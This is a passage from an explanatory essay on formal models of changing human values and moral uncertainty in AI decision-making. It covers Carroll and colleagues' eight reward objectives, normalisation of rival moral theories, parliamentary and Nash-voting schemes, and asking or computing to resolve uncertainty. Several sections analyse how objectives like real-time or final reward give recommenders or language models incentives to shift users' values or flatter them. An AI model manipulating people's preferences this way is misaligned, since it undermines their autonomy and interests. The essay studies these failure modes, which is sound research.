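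Initial reward looks better here because Bob starts as his natural self. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the same system feeds him conspiracy content indefinitely, and if he drifts out of the habit by chance, it draws him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later might not help, because he would say he wants things to stay as they are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry that a system closely fitted to a whole society's past preferences could match its current ones less and less as norms change.

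Adjusting the numbers would not fix the problem with real-time reward. A defender might say that if natural Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist for years, his −100 should grow with the number of years. But influenced Bob could then raise his own figure in response, and the two could keep doing this indefinitely.

Maximizing real-time reward can also go against what every self wants. In another of their examples, a person's first self values inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the second values them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by 5. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences the person, though neither self wants it to, because the second self rates both options higher. The claim that the person is happier this way assumes that both selves rate on the same scale.

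### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. "Doing nothing" is a fixed policy of inaction, and the natural course of a person's values is the course those values would take under that policy.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts at each step | What the system does with natural Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Converts him, given three steps or more | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
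| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him, even with one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in the starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been at that step if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Can't help people to improve on the natural course of their values |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter the course of his values | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
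| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no regard for later steps | Leaves him alone | Ignores delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen θ | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Several of these resemble methods in use. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count clicks and other engagement as they occur, which is close to real-time reward. Language models are commonly trained on people's judgements of finished responses, which is close to final reward if readers are seen as changing their minds while they read. A model can then score well by flattering the reader. Carroll and colleagues admit that this interpretation is a stretch, and all their comparisons with existing methods rest on simplifying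 assumptions.

The objectives that leave Bob alone can still do harm in other cases. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would dislike the life once he became a poet. An assistant that maximises initial reward evaluates every step by his original ambition, so it makes him a poet and keeps him one, while his own later evaluation is −10 at every step. The assistant therefore changes his values, even though its objective ignores such changes. Myopic reward gives the same result, and so does natural shifts reward, since Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone.

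The cooking game shows how both early candidates can lead a robot to interfere with a player. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who loves onions can collect more bonuses than one who loves plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to block the plates until a plate-lover gives up and learns to enjoy onions. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop her from delivering even one onion, in case she starts to enjoy it.

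ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, combines two conditions. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected sum of R_θ under policy π, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but every possible Taylor agrees that remaining stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, without having to compare the cook's rewards with the teacher's.

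With Bob, the system isn't allowed to act, since showing him the content even once is 110 worse by his natural self's values. I think the veto is a sensible safeguard where a mistake would be serious, but it has two odd features. Any self that some policy could produce has the same veto as the actual person, even if no one intends to produce it. The result also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Since a news feed has to show something, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in an example about clickbait, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

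*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a looser constraint, which limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from what they would be under a baseline policy, with a maximum for each step and a budget for the whole period. Suppose we measure the distance by the difference in the probability that Bob is a conspiracy theorist. Each step he spends as one then uses 1 unit, so a budget of 3 allows three such steps. This gives the designer an option between unrestricted influence and inaction, but it limits good and bad influence equally.

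### How far ahead the system plans

The real-time system converts Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead, which might suggest that designers should keep planning horizons short. Some kinds of influence take many steps, and a system with a short horizon can't carry them out during training. Others lower reward at first and raise it later, as with Bob.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about the second kind for finite, deterministic models with two possible θs in which the change can't be undone. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy earns without it, then maximising real-time reward leads to influence once the horizon is long enough. The reward given up to bring about the change is fixed, so it matters less as the number of steps grows. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, but the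 arithmetic is the same.

A short horizon can also leave out later harms. Clickbait pleases users at first but disillusions them later, so a system will recommend it when optimizing one step ahead but not when optimizing further ahead. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Both effects can occur in the same model. In one example, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that. Over five steps, influence earns 4 in total and inaction earns 5, but over six steps, influence earns 10 and inaction earns 6. Influence stays ahead up to fifteen steps, where it earns 19 against 15, and falls behind at sixteen, with 15 against 16. A designer who tested this system only with horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem at either.

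It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but it scored each by how much it would add to the whole viewing session. If engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges to the policy a long-range planner would find.

### The same table for growth and manipulation

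We can rewrite this problem, like any meta-MDP, as an ordinary MDP with a single reward function over pairs (s, θ). But an ordinary MDP needs one reward for each entry in its table, so the modeller must first decide which of a person's selves is the judge. When Bob is already a conspiracy theorist and the system shows him more content, the reward is +100 if his present self is the judge and −100 if his natural self is.

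Writing R_θ(s, a) in every entry is not neutral, because it amounts to choosing real-time reward, the objective that led to Bob's conversion. Using initial reward requires a state that also contains the values Bob started with. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule U that scores whole histories, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies, provided its states record the history. This reformulation works equally well for all eight objectives, so it can't help us choose between them.

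The numbers may not be enough to make the choice either. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it.

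These numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No objective that depends only on the transition table and the reward functions can produce both behaviors, because those inputs are the same in the two cases.

An obvious objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. The content may have deceived Bob, while Diana may have signed up for the nudges, and a modeller could add these facts to the state. I think that's right, so the argument is about what typical models include rather than what an MDP can express. But the new state variable has no effect until somebody decides how much worse a change of values is if deception caused it. Carroll and colleagues add that people would struggle to express all the relevant facts as rewards, and that a system used by millions would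 meet far more cases than its designers could settle by hand.

The same problem arises when no one is trying to influence anyone. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral preferences shift gradually. If they are working out what they think, their later answers express better-formed preferences and should count for more. If the shift is noise, a method that resists noise would be better.

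### Parfit, Paul and Pettigrew

Carroll and colleagues adapted the story of the unhappy poet from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and they also discuss two theories of rational choice from the book. According to the present-aim theory, you should act on the aims you have now and give no special weight to the aims you will have later. This resembles initial reward, so the would-be poet should start writing. According to the self-interest theory, he should do what is best for him in the long run, even if it conflicts with what he wants now. That may well mean giving up poetry, but "best in the long run" is too vague to specify a reward function.

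The present-aim theory has another problem if people reconsider as they go. The ambitious man takes up poetry, then drops it when he is unhappy as a poet. If his ambition then returns, he will keep starting and quitting, acting on his present aims each time.

In a 1982 paper, Parfit denied that a person could in practice judge their life as a whole from no particular point in time, since every judgement is made at some time. This is a difficulty for privileged reward if the chosen θ is supposed to be a timeless view of the person's life.

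L. A. Paul, an American philosopher, argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had earlier made a related point about "big decisions", which change the values a person would use to assess them. The woman who had never eaten a banana could put a probability on liking it because her tastes were fixed, but deciding to become a parent changes the standard by which a person judges that decision. The DR-MDP makes Paul's claim more precise. We can calculate the best policy for the childless self and the best policy for the parent, but if they differ, the model gives no basis for choosing between them.

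Paul is less sceptical about choosing for others. In 2019, she and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that a manipulated person may approve of the manipulation. Influenced Bob, for example, would approve. Pettigrew's stronger test requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it, and Carroll and colleagues say their UD condition generalises this test. Diana's nudge fails Pettigrew's test as well, because she objects to the nudge while she is tired.

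Pettigrew has a more permissive theory for people who are choosing for themselves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that they maximise a weighted average of the utility functions of their different selves, past, present and future. Suppose Bob's influenced self gets weight w and his natural self gets 1 − w. The influenced self prefers being shown the content by 200 per step, and the natural self prefers being left alone by 110. Showing the content is better on average when

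200w > 110(1 − w)

which means w > 0.355. The influenced self prevails with little more than a third of the weight because it feels more strongly.

This answers Paul by telling a person how to choose, but Paul was not convinced, and the theory faces other objections. It needs weights, and it isn't clear where they should come from in a plan with many steps. If Bob revises them as he goes, he may not carry out his plans. Say he gives his influenced self a weight of 0.3 while he is his natural self, and 0.7 once he is influenced. His natural self would leave instructions to get him out if he were drawn in, and his influenced self would cancel them. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights and utilities can be separated. Natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about the pleasures of a future conspiracy theorist, so weighting it would count the same attitude twice.

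Others object to adding up well-being over time at all. James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" model in 1986, and Connie Rosati has discussed the view that the storyline of a life contributes to well-being in its own right. On that view, a life that goes from misery to contentment may be better than the same years in reverse order. A reward that depends on the whole history could represent this, but none of the eight objectives does so with ordinary step-by-step rewards.

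### An agent that chooses its own goals

Unlike Derek's assistant, which decides whether to change Derek's values, the agent in Gershman's meta-MDP changes its own. Its meta-state is again a goal g and an internal condition ω, and its higher-level action is to choose the next goal. Gershman calls the higher-level value function a subjective function because it depends on the agent's condition as well as the task.

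Formally, any subjective function is as good as any other, so Gershman offers five criteria for a good one. It should lead the agent to take on a broad range of goals instead of cycling through a few. The range should grow efficiently, so the agent should favour goals it can achieve and move on once it has achieved them. The agent should be able to compute the function with the machinery it already uses for pursuing goals. The function should be hard to game by self-deception, and it shouldn't depend too much on design choices such as whether hunger is part of the state.

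Ordinary value fails the first test, because an agent that maximised it would keep choosing the nearest achievable goal. Gershman proposes expected prediction error instead. The prediction error at step t is

δ_t = R_g(s_t) + γ V̂_g(s_t+1) − V̂_g(s_t)

where V̂_g is the agent's current estimate of how much reward it will get in pursuit of g. The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected. The higher-level value of a goal is the expected discounted sum of these errors. If V̂_g stays fixed during the calculation, each γ V̂_g(s_t+1) cancels against the next term, and only the first estimate is left:

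U_g(s) = E[ δ₀ + γ δ₁ + γ² δ₂ + … ] = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s)

A goal is thus attractive to the extent that it will go better than the agent thinks. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can remain at a goal once it gets there, earning 1 at each step:

| Goal | True value V | Estimate V̂ | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step away, already mastered | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Two steps away, new | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
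| Two steps away, overrated | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 |
| Out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A value maximiser picks the mastered goal, while an agent that maximises expected prediction error picks the new one until its estimate becomes accurate.

Good's theorem about free information doesn't hold for this agent, because learning the truth about something it overrates would be a disappointment, which it has reason to put off. Gershman connects this with people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the test. But people and animals also seek out information they can't use, which Gershman explains by supposing that their estimates are too low. Because the account can explain both avoiding and seeking information, it needs an independent measure of those estimates before such findings can count strongly in its favour.

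What stops an agent that sets its own rewards from declaring every state wonderful? Gershman's answer is that it would soon come to expect wonderful states, so its prediction errors would fall to zero. It could keep the errors large by learning slowly, but this would reduce the value it obtains. To make that loss count, Gershman uses a mixture:

αV_g + (1 − α)U_g = V_g − (1 − α)V̂_g

with α between 0 and 1. The two protections pull against each other. In the example above, an agent that finds every state rewarding has a true value of 10 and, once it has learned this, an estimate of 10, so it scores 10α. The new goal scores 8.1 whatever α is. Self-deception therefore wins when α exceeds 0.81. Gershman suggests that people may differ in α, and that this may determine how prone they are to deceive themselves.

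Gershman's evidence comes from existing psychology and neuroscience. The theory is not yet a practical algorithm, but it fits some familiar behaviour. When experimenters told young children to fetch a pencil, most took one within easy reach. When invited to play a game to get one, the children tended to jump for the high ones. Adults pursue arbitrary goals just as efficiently, and one man, for example, holds a record for having visited 46,495 pubs.

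The theory is about how agents choose goals, and in it there is no correct reward function for them to discover. If the patient takes up walking enthusiastically and loses interest once it becomes easy, expected prediction error might explain why, but the carer couldn't use it to find out whether walking was worth the pain.

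## How can rewards from rival hypotheses be compared?

To work out whether to ask the relative, the carer averaged rewards under hypothesis A (the patient mainly wants mobility) with rewards under hypothesis B (she mainly wants relief from pain). This assumes that ten points represent the same amount of good under A as under B. Suppose another modeller multiplies all of B's rewards by ten but keeps the carer's starting belief and the relative's reliability the same. Treatment y, which removes the pain, is then worth 100 under B.

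| | Belief in A | Worth of x | Worth of y | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting now | 0.6 | 6 | 40 | y |
| After the answer "A" | 0.857 | 8.57 | 14.3 | y |
| After the answer "B" | 0.273 | 2.73 | 72.7 | y |

The carer now gives y whatever the relative says. Asking leads to an average of 0.56 × 14.3 + 0.44 × 72.7 = 40, the same as acting at once. The value of the answer before any fee therefore falls from 2 to 0, even though nobody has learned anything new about the patient or the relative.

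If we multiply B's rewards by k instead of ten, the answer has value only when k is between 0.375 and 6. Below that range the carer gives x whatever the answer, and above it the carer gives y. The answer is most valuable at k = 1.5, where the two treatments have equal expected rewards before the carer learns the answer.

Both modellers have described B correctly. A utility function U represents a set of preferences, including preferences between gambles, and kU + c represents the same preferences for any positive k and any c. A carer who was certain of B would therefore make the same choices with either set of numbers. Adding c to the total reward of every history under B doesn't change an uncertain carer's choices either, because it raises the average for every option equally. Changing k can change them, because k determines how much B counts relative to A.

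Watching the patient choose won't reveal k either. In the Boltzmann model, her choice probabilities depend on β times the value of each action, so making the rewards ten times as large and β one tenth the size leaves those probabilities unchanged.

### When the theories share a unit

Philosophers have studied this problem mainly for moral theories. The belief is then a set of credences, C_i, and each theory has a choiceworthiness function, W_i, which represents how strong the reasons for each option are. As a default, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend maximising expected choiceworthiness:

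EC(a) = Σ_i C_i W_i(a)

This is equivalent to the carer's average reward, so it also needs a common unit. Some theories plausibly share one. If two theories disagree only about whether fish matter, their shared judgements about people can serve as the scale.

Agreement between theories is not always enough to set an exchange rate between their units, though. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism, which adds up well-being, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for the worse off. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Both theories imply that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so we might try to equate the value of saving one life across the theories. Suppose the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's years of life. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian,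 so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If they are 64, saving one is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian. One prioritarian unit then equals about 16.5 utilitarian units (the book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets 18), which contradicts the first exchange rate.

Even with a common unit, a theory with very little credence can decide everything if it says that enough is at stake. This is the problem of fanaticism. If the carer's credence in B is only 0.001 and y is worth K under B, the carer gives y whenever

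0.001 × K > 0.999 × 10

which means K > 9,990. Further evidence helps only up to a point. Each independent answer of "A" divides the odds on B by four, so a theory with stakes four times as large cancels it. If the stakes are infinite, no finite number of fallible answers is enough.

I don't think fanaticism alone refutes the formula. People buy insurance against unlikely disasters, and an unlikely moral disaster may deserve the same attention. Fanaticism is a much more serious worry if K comes from an arbitrary choice of unit, because a modeller can then make almost any theory determine the decision by rescaling its rewards.

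### Giving each theory an equal say

If theories have no common unit, a modeller can try to give them equal influence for equal credence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option in a decision as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. This would undo the multiplication by ten. Andrew Sepielli objected that the rule is arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a principle of "equal say" could justify such a rule, but they argue that Lockhart's rule doesn't satisfy it. Instead, they divide each theory's values by their standard deviation, σ_i, which measures how spread out they are:

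V_i(a) = (W_i(a) − μ_i) / σ_i

Here μ_i is theory i's average over the options. The best option has the highest credence-weighted sum, Σ_i C_i V_i(a). In the treatment example, A gives x a score of +1 and y a score of −1, while B does the reverse. Treatment x therefore gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and is the best option for any value of k.

With only two options, however, every theory that isn't indifferent gives scores of +1 and −1. The option favoured by theories with more than half the total credence is then always chosen, however little is at stake according to those theories. To make stakes count, the modeller has to calculate σ_i over many decisions, some more important than others. MacAskill and colleagues discuss whether to normalise within the decision at hand or over all possible decisions, which matters a great deal when decisions are made in sequence.

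Some theories only rank options, without implying how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule. An option's score under a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and the rule weights these scores by credence. They reject it for theories that contain more information than a ranking. Recall treatment z, which gives some movement and some relief and is worth 7 under both hypotheses. The scores are:

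| | x | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under A | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Under B | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted, with 0.6 on A | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The rule selects x, and would still select it if z were worth 9.9 under both hypotheses.

### Bargains, and values without theories

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Their preferred version uses proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In the carer's parliament, 60% of the delegates represent A and 40% represent B. If each group votes for its favourite, A's delegates can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B's 0.4 × 10 = 4. Treatment z would give both groups 7, so they have reason to agree on it. Multiplying B's rewards by ten changes its 4 and 7 to 40 and 70, and both groups still gain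 by agreeing on z.

The delegates need some way to enforce the bargain. If B's delegates vote for z but A's break their promise and vote for x, A's delegates can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, compared with 7 if they keep it. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that actually drawing the winning vote at random is also dangerous when an agent votes at every step. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.001 favours shutting down the internet for ever, and its delegates reach no bargain with the others. The probability that it wins at least once in 1,000 draws is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

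Jennifer Rose Carr, in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), tries to avoid comparing theories at all. The agent spreads its credence over hypotheses about how valuable each option is, and maximises

EV(a) = Σ_v v · b(a has value v)

Philosophers call this value "de dicto", meaning the value the option really has, rather than its value according to a particular theory. The carer might think that y has a 0.4 chance of being worth 10 and a 0.6 chance of being worth nothing, without naming any theory.

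This removes the theories from the formula, but the carer still has to put every possible value on one scale. In *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, Aboodi (2022) argues in reply to Carr that the difficulty is how to justify comparisons of value, and that it isn't specific to comparing whole theories. Aboodi nevertheless thinks that Carr's method can be put into practice. The objection seems right to me in the treatment example, because whatever would justify writing 10 instead of 100 for relief from pain would also have determined k.

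Averaging over uncertainty about the scale doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the carer thinks B's unit is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0.1 of A's units. Measured in A's units, B's unit is worth (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05 on average, which favours y. But measured in B's units, A's unit is also worth 5.05 on average, which favours x. The carer still has to choose which unit to hold constant, which is the original problem.

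### Trolley problems in a gridworld

In an MDP, a theory has to evaluate a long series of small actions instead of a few complete options. Ecoffet and Lehman give each theory its own reward function, W_i(s, a, s'), and a credence. They test their agents on grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent steps on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. Their "utilitarianism" counts everyone harmed, while their "deontology" counts only harm that the agent causes:

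| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

When we maximise expected choiceworthiness here, the chosen action can depend on how we scale each theory's rewards. With X = 5, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 0.2. Changing deontology's −1 to −10 leaves its preferences the same but raises the threshold to 0.71. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use this method only for comparable theories, and propose two others for theories that are not comparable.

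In **Nash voting**, each theory has a subagent, and all subagents start with equal voting budgets. At every step, the subagents vote for or against each action. The program weights the votes by the credence in each theory, takes the action with the highest total and subtracts the size of each subagent's votes from its budget. The subagents learn by competing with one another, each to maximize reward under its own theory.

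Giving theories equal budgets and weighting their votes by credence afterwards prevents a theory from gaining influence by being split into versions. Suppose the designer instead divided the budget by credence, and a vote of size v used v² of it. With a credence of 0.4, deontology would get √0.4 = 0.63 votes on the trolley problem, and utilitarianism would win with √0.6 = 0.77. But if the designer split deontology into two versions with credence 0.2 each, together they would get 2√0.2 = 0.89 votes and win, even though the total credence in deontology had not changed.

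**Variance-SARSA** removes the opportunity to vote strategically. It estimates Q_i(s, a), the total that theory i can expect if the agent takes action a and then follows the joint policy. It then normalises the estimates and chooses

π(s) = argmax_a Σ_i C_i [Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)] / σ_i

where μ_i(s) is the average over actions in state s. To get σ_i, the program calculates the variance across actions in each state, averages it over the states the policy visits, and takes the square root.

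The estimates must be based on the joint policy that the agent will follow. In one grid, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but it must first lie to his guard. Ordinary Q-learning calculates the utilitarian estimate as if the agent will push the man after lying. Lying therefore wins the first vote, but pushing often loses the second, so the agent has lied for nothing. SARSA, a learning rule that uses the action the agent actually takes next, largely removes this mistake.

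The two methods failed in different ways:

| Grid | Nash voting | Variance-SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley or do nothing | The theory with more credence wins, whatever X is | Diverts it more readily as X rises |
| The same, with a compromise available | Never chooses the compromise, apart from minor artefacts | Chooses it when the credences are close |
| Lie to the guard, then push | Lies for nothing in rare cases | Lies for nothing in rare cases |
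| The same as the first grid, with a "doomsday" button | Unaffected by the button | Often stops diverting the trolley, though it never presses the button |

Nash voting ignores the stakes in the first grid because each subagent has only one decision to influence and uses its whole voting budget on it. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in one episode, the subagents sometimes saved votes for a second problem that might matter more. The compromise in the second grid is to divert the trolley towards two people, which is not the best option under either theory. Nash voting began to choose it occasionally once the subagents had trained without knowing which theory they would face.

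A one-step simplification shows how much the doomsday button can shift the agent's decision threshold. Suppose X varies evenly from 1 to 10, as in the experiments, and σ_i is calculated over all those cases. Without the button, at X = 5, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 0.57. The button is worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Including it raises utilitarianism's σ from 2.6 to 140 and deontology's from 0.5 to 4.5, which raises the threshold to 0.89. Pressing the button is the worst option under both theories, but adding it reduces utilitarianism's influence on the trolley decision more because its σ grows by a larger factor.

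These experiments are small and illustrative. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once. Nash voting often did not stabilize, and for unstable runs they chose the plot that looked closest to an equilibrium.

Credences stay constant during an episode. The program draws new ones at the start of each training episode and gives them to the networks as input, so a designer can change them later without retraining. Ecoffet and Lehman leave it to future work to have the agent revise its own credences from experience.

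### Comparing policies by what could be said against them

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, avoid a common unit in another way. Their Multi-Moral MDP has a finite horizon and adds a set of moral theories to the usual states, actions and transition probabilities. The theories have ranks instead of credences. Ranks may be tied and don't change during an episode. A theory can evaluate histories by a number or by whether the agent broke a rule.

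The method builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, which is to imagine each way a decision might turn out and ask whether one could still defend it. Suppose policy π has led to history h. A theory provides an objection if another policy could have led to a better history and also looked better in advance. A higher-ranked theory that favours π blocks the objection. The planner minimises

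N(π) = Σ_h P(h) n(π, h)

where P(h) is the probability of h under π and n(π, h) is the number of objections.

In one example, a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Help will arrive in two hours. If he waits, he dies with probability 0.6 in each hour, so his chance of surviving is 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals the insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

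If we add an absolute rule against stealing and rank it equally with utilitarianism, Hal should wait. Waiting scores 0.84 because, if he waits and dies, the utilitarian can object that stealing looked better and might have saved everyone. Kolker and colleagues give stealing a worse score of 1 because the rule condemns every outcome of it. Their worked example counts each condemned outcome once. Read literally, their formula would count three objections to each outcome of stealing, one for each way waiting could have gone, but Hal should still wait.

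The planning algorithm first searches for policies that no other policy beats on one consideration while matching it on all the rest. It expands only the states that such policies might reach. It then lists the possible histories of each remaining policy and counts the objections. Kolker and colleagues ran it on a larger version of Hal's problem, with 286 combinations of state and time, and each run took less than a tenth of a second. When Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare are equally ranked theories, Hal steals the insulin. He still steals it when they add the rule against stealing, and if the rule permits theft with compensation, he leaves as much money as he can. The number of histories can grow exponentially, so they recommend the algorithm only for small problems.

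Multiplying a theory's utilities by ten would change nothing here, because an objection depends only on which history and which policy is better. For the same reason, a history worse by one point counts as much as one worse by a thousand. Strict ranks also create a kind of fanaticism, even without large numbers. If Carla's welfare ranks above Hal's, he must stay at home, because no benefit to him can justify any risk to her.

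### Does the scale survive the next step?

Neither model lets credences or ranks change during an episode, so the agent has no reason to ask which theory is right. In a meta-MDP where beliefs can change, the agent also needs a reward scale that doesn't change with them.

Suppose the carer uses the original numbers and normalises by variance within each decision. Considering only x and y, the carer plans to ask the relative, give x after "A" and y after "B", and expects 6.5 after the fee. During the conversation, the relative mentions a third treatment, w, which is worth −90 under A and 0 under B. Nobody would choose w, since y is better under both hypotheses, but including it raises A's standard deviation to 45, while B's is 4.7. After the answer "A", the weighted advantage of x over y is 0.857 × 10/45 = 0.19, and that of y over x is 0.143 × 10/4.7 = 0.30. The carer therefore gives y after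 either answer. On the scale the carer used when deciding to ask, this plan is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, compared with 6 for giving x at once.

Averaging the variance over the states that the policy visits can also fail. Ecoffet and Lehman describe an MDP in which two theories have equal credence and each ranks a different first action higher by 100 points. Whichever action the agent takes, it then faces a smaller choice, on which both theories agree. After action a₀, the options in this second choice differ by 4 points under the theory that ranks a₀ lower and by 20 under the other. Averaged over the two states, the variances are 1,252 and 1,300. The theory that ranks a₀ lower has the smaller variance, so it gets slightly more weight, and the agent switches to a₁. The problem is symmetrical, so the new variances favour a₀, and Variance-SARSA switches back and forth for ever. A policy that chooses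 each action half the time would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm that they expect would find it.

Changing credences would make rewards even harder to compare. In Variance-SARSA, each σ_i depends on the policy, and the policy depends on the credences. An agent that updated its credences halfway through an episode could therefore change the exchange rate between two theories, even if neither theory's evaluation of any outcome had changed.

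A modeller can avoid this by choosing one scaling factor for each hypothesis before the process starts and keeping it throughout. The Bellman equation over states and beliefs then applies as before, and free information can't lower the expected reward. But the modeller still has to choose which decisions to use when calculating the factors. The carer gives y without asking anyone if w is on the list from the start, and asks the relative if it isn't.

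## Can moral reflection be written as a transition?

When all its hypotheses share one scale, a meta-MDP can let beliefs about rewards change from step to step. So far, the carer's beliefs have changed in response to outside information, such as a relative's answer. But the carer could also spend an hour thinking about whether mobility matters more than pain relief. To model that hour, we have to specify what the carer might conclude, how likely each conclusion is, and how strongly it should count as evidence.

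### Asking what is right

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats ethical learning as a POMDP whose hidden state includes a single correct ethical utility function. Because that function never changes, the agent can't make its task easier by avoiding information, whereas the agent in the career grid did so by taking the money without asking.

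The first example is the dilemma of cake or death. The agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes is right and that killing people is right. Baking a cake earns a reward of 1 if baking is right, killing three people earns 3 if killing is right, and the wrong action earns nothing. The expected reward is therefore 0.5 for baking and 1.5 for killing, so the agent should kill if it has no one to ask. In the example, however, it can ask a companion who always knows the answer, without losing any reward. Asking first has an expected reward of ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so the agent should ask.

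In the second example, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7, while on the long route the object burns with probability 0.05. Asking costs 0.5 and gives a certain answer. Without discounting, Abel and colleagues' values in a fire are:

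| | Person prefers the robot | Person prefers the object |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Take the short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire. On these figures, though, asking is best only if the robot's belief that the person prefers the object is between 0.625 and 0.97. At even odds, asking is worth 5.6, slightly less than taking the long route.

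Abel and colleagues also argue that such an agent wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether those experiments are wrong, because it avoids ways of learning that would sacrifice too much expected reward. This protection depends on the agent's prior, since an agent that was almost sure the experiments were harmless would expect to lose very little reward by performing them.

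They intend "ask" to cover demonstrations, feedback and conversation, and they leave open who should teach the agent and what it should do when teachers disagree. All of these methods require somebody who already has an answer to give. If neither the patient nor her relatives have ever thought about the choice between mobility and comfort, someone has to work it out.

### Thinking as an action

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) distinguishes external information from internal information, which results from thinking or computing. In a metareasoning MDP, the agent receives a negative reward for each computation until it stops and chooses. This model treats internal information much like external information.

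*Learning to select computations*, by Callaway, Lieder, Griffiths and others, defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the costs of computing. Stopping has a value of zero, so the agent stops when no computation has a positive value.

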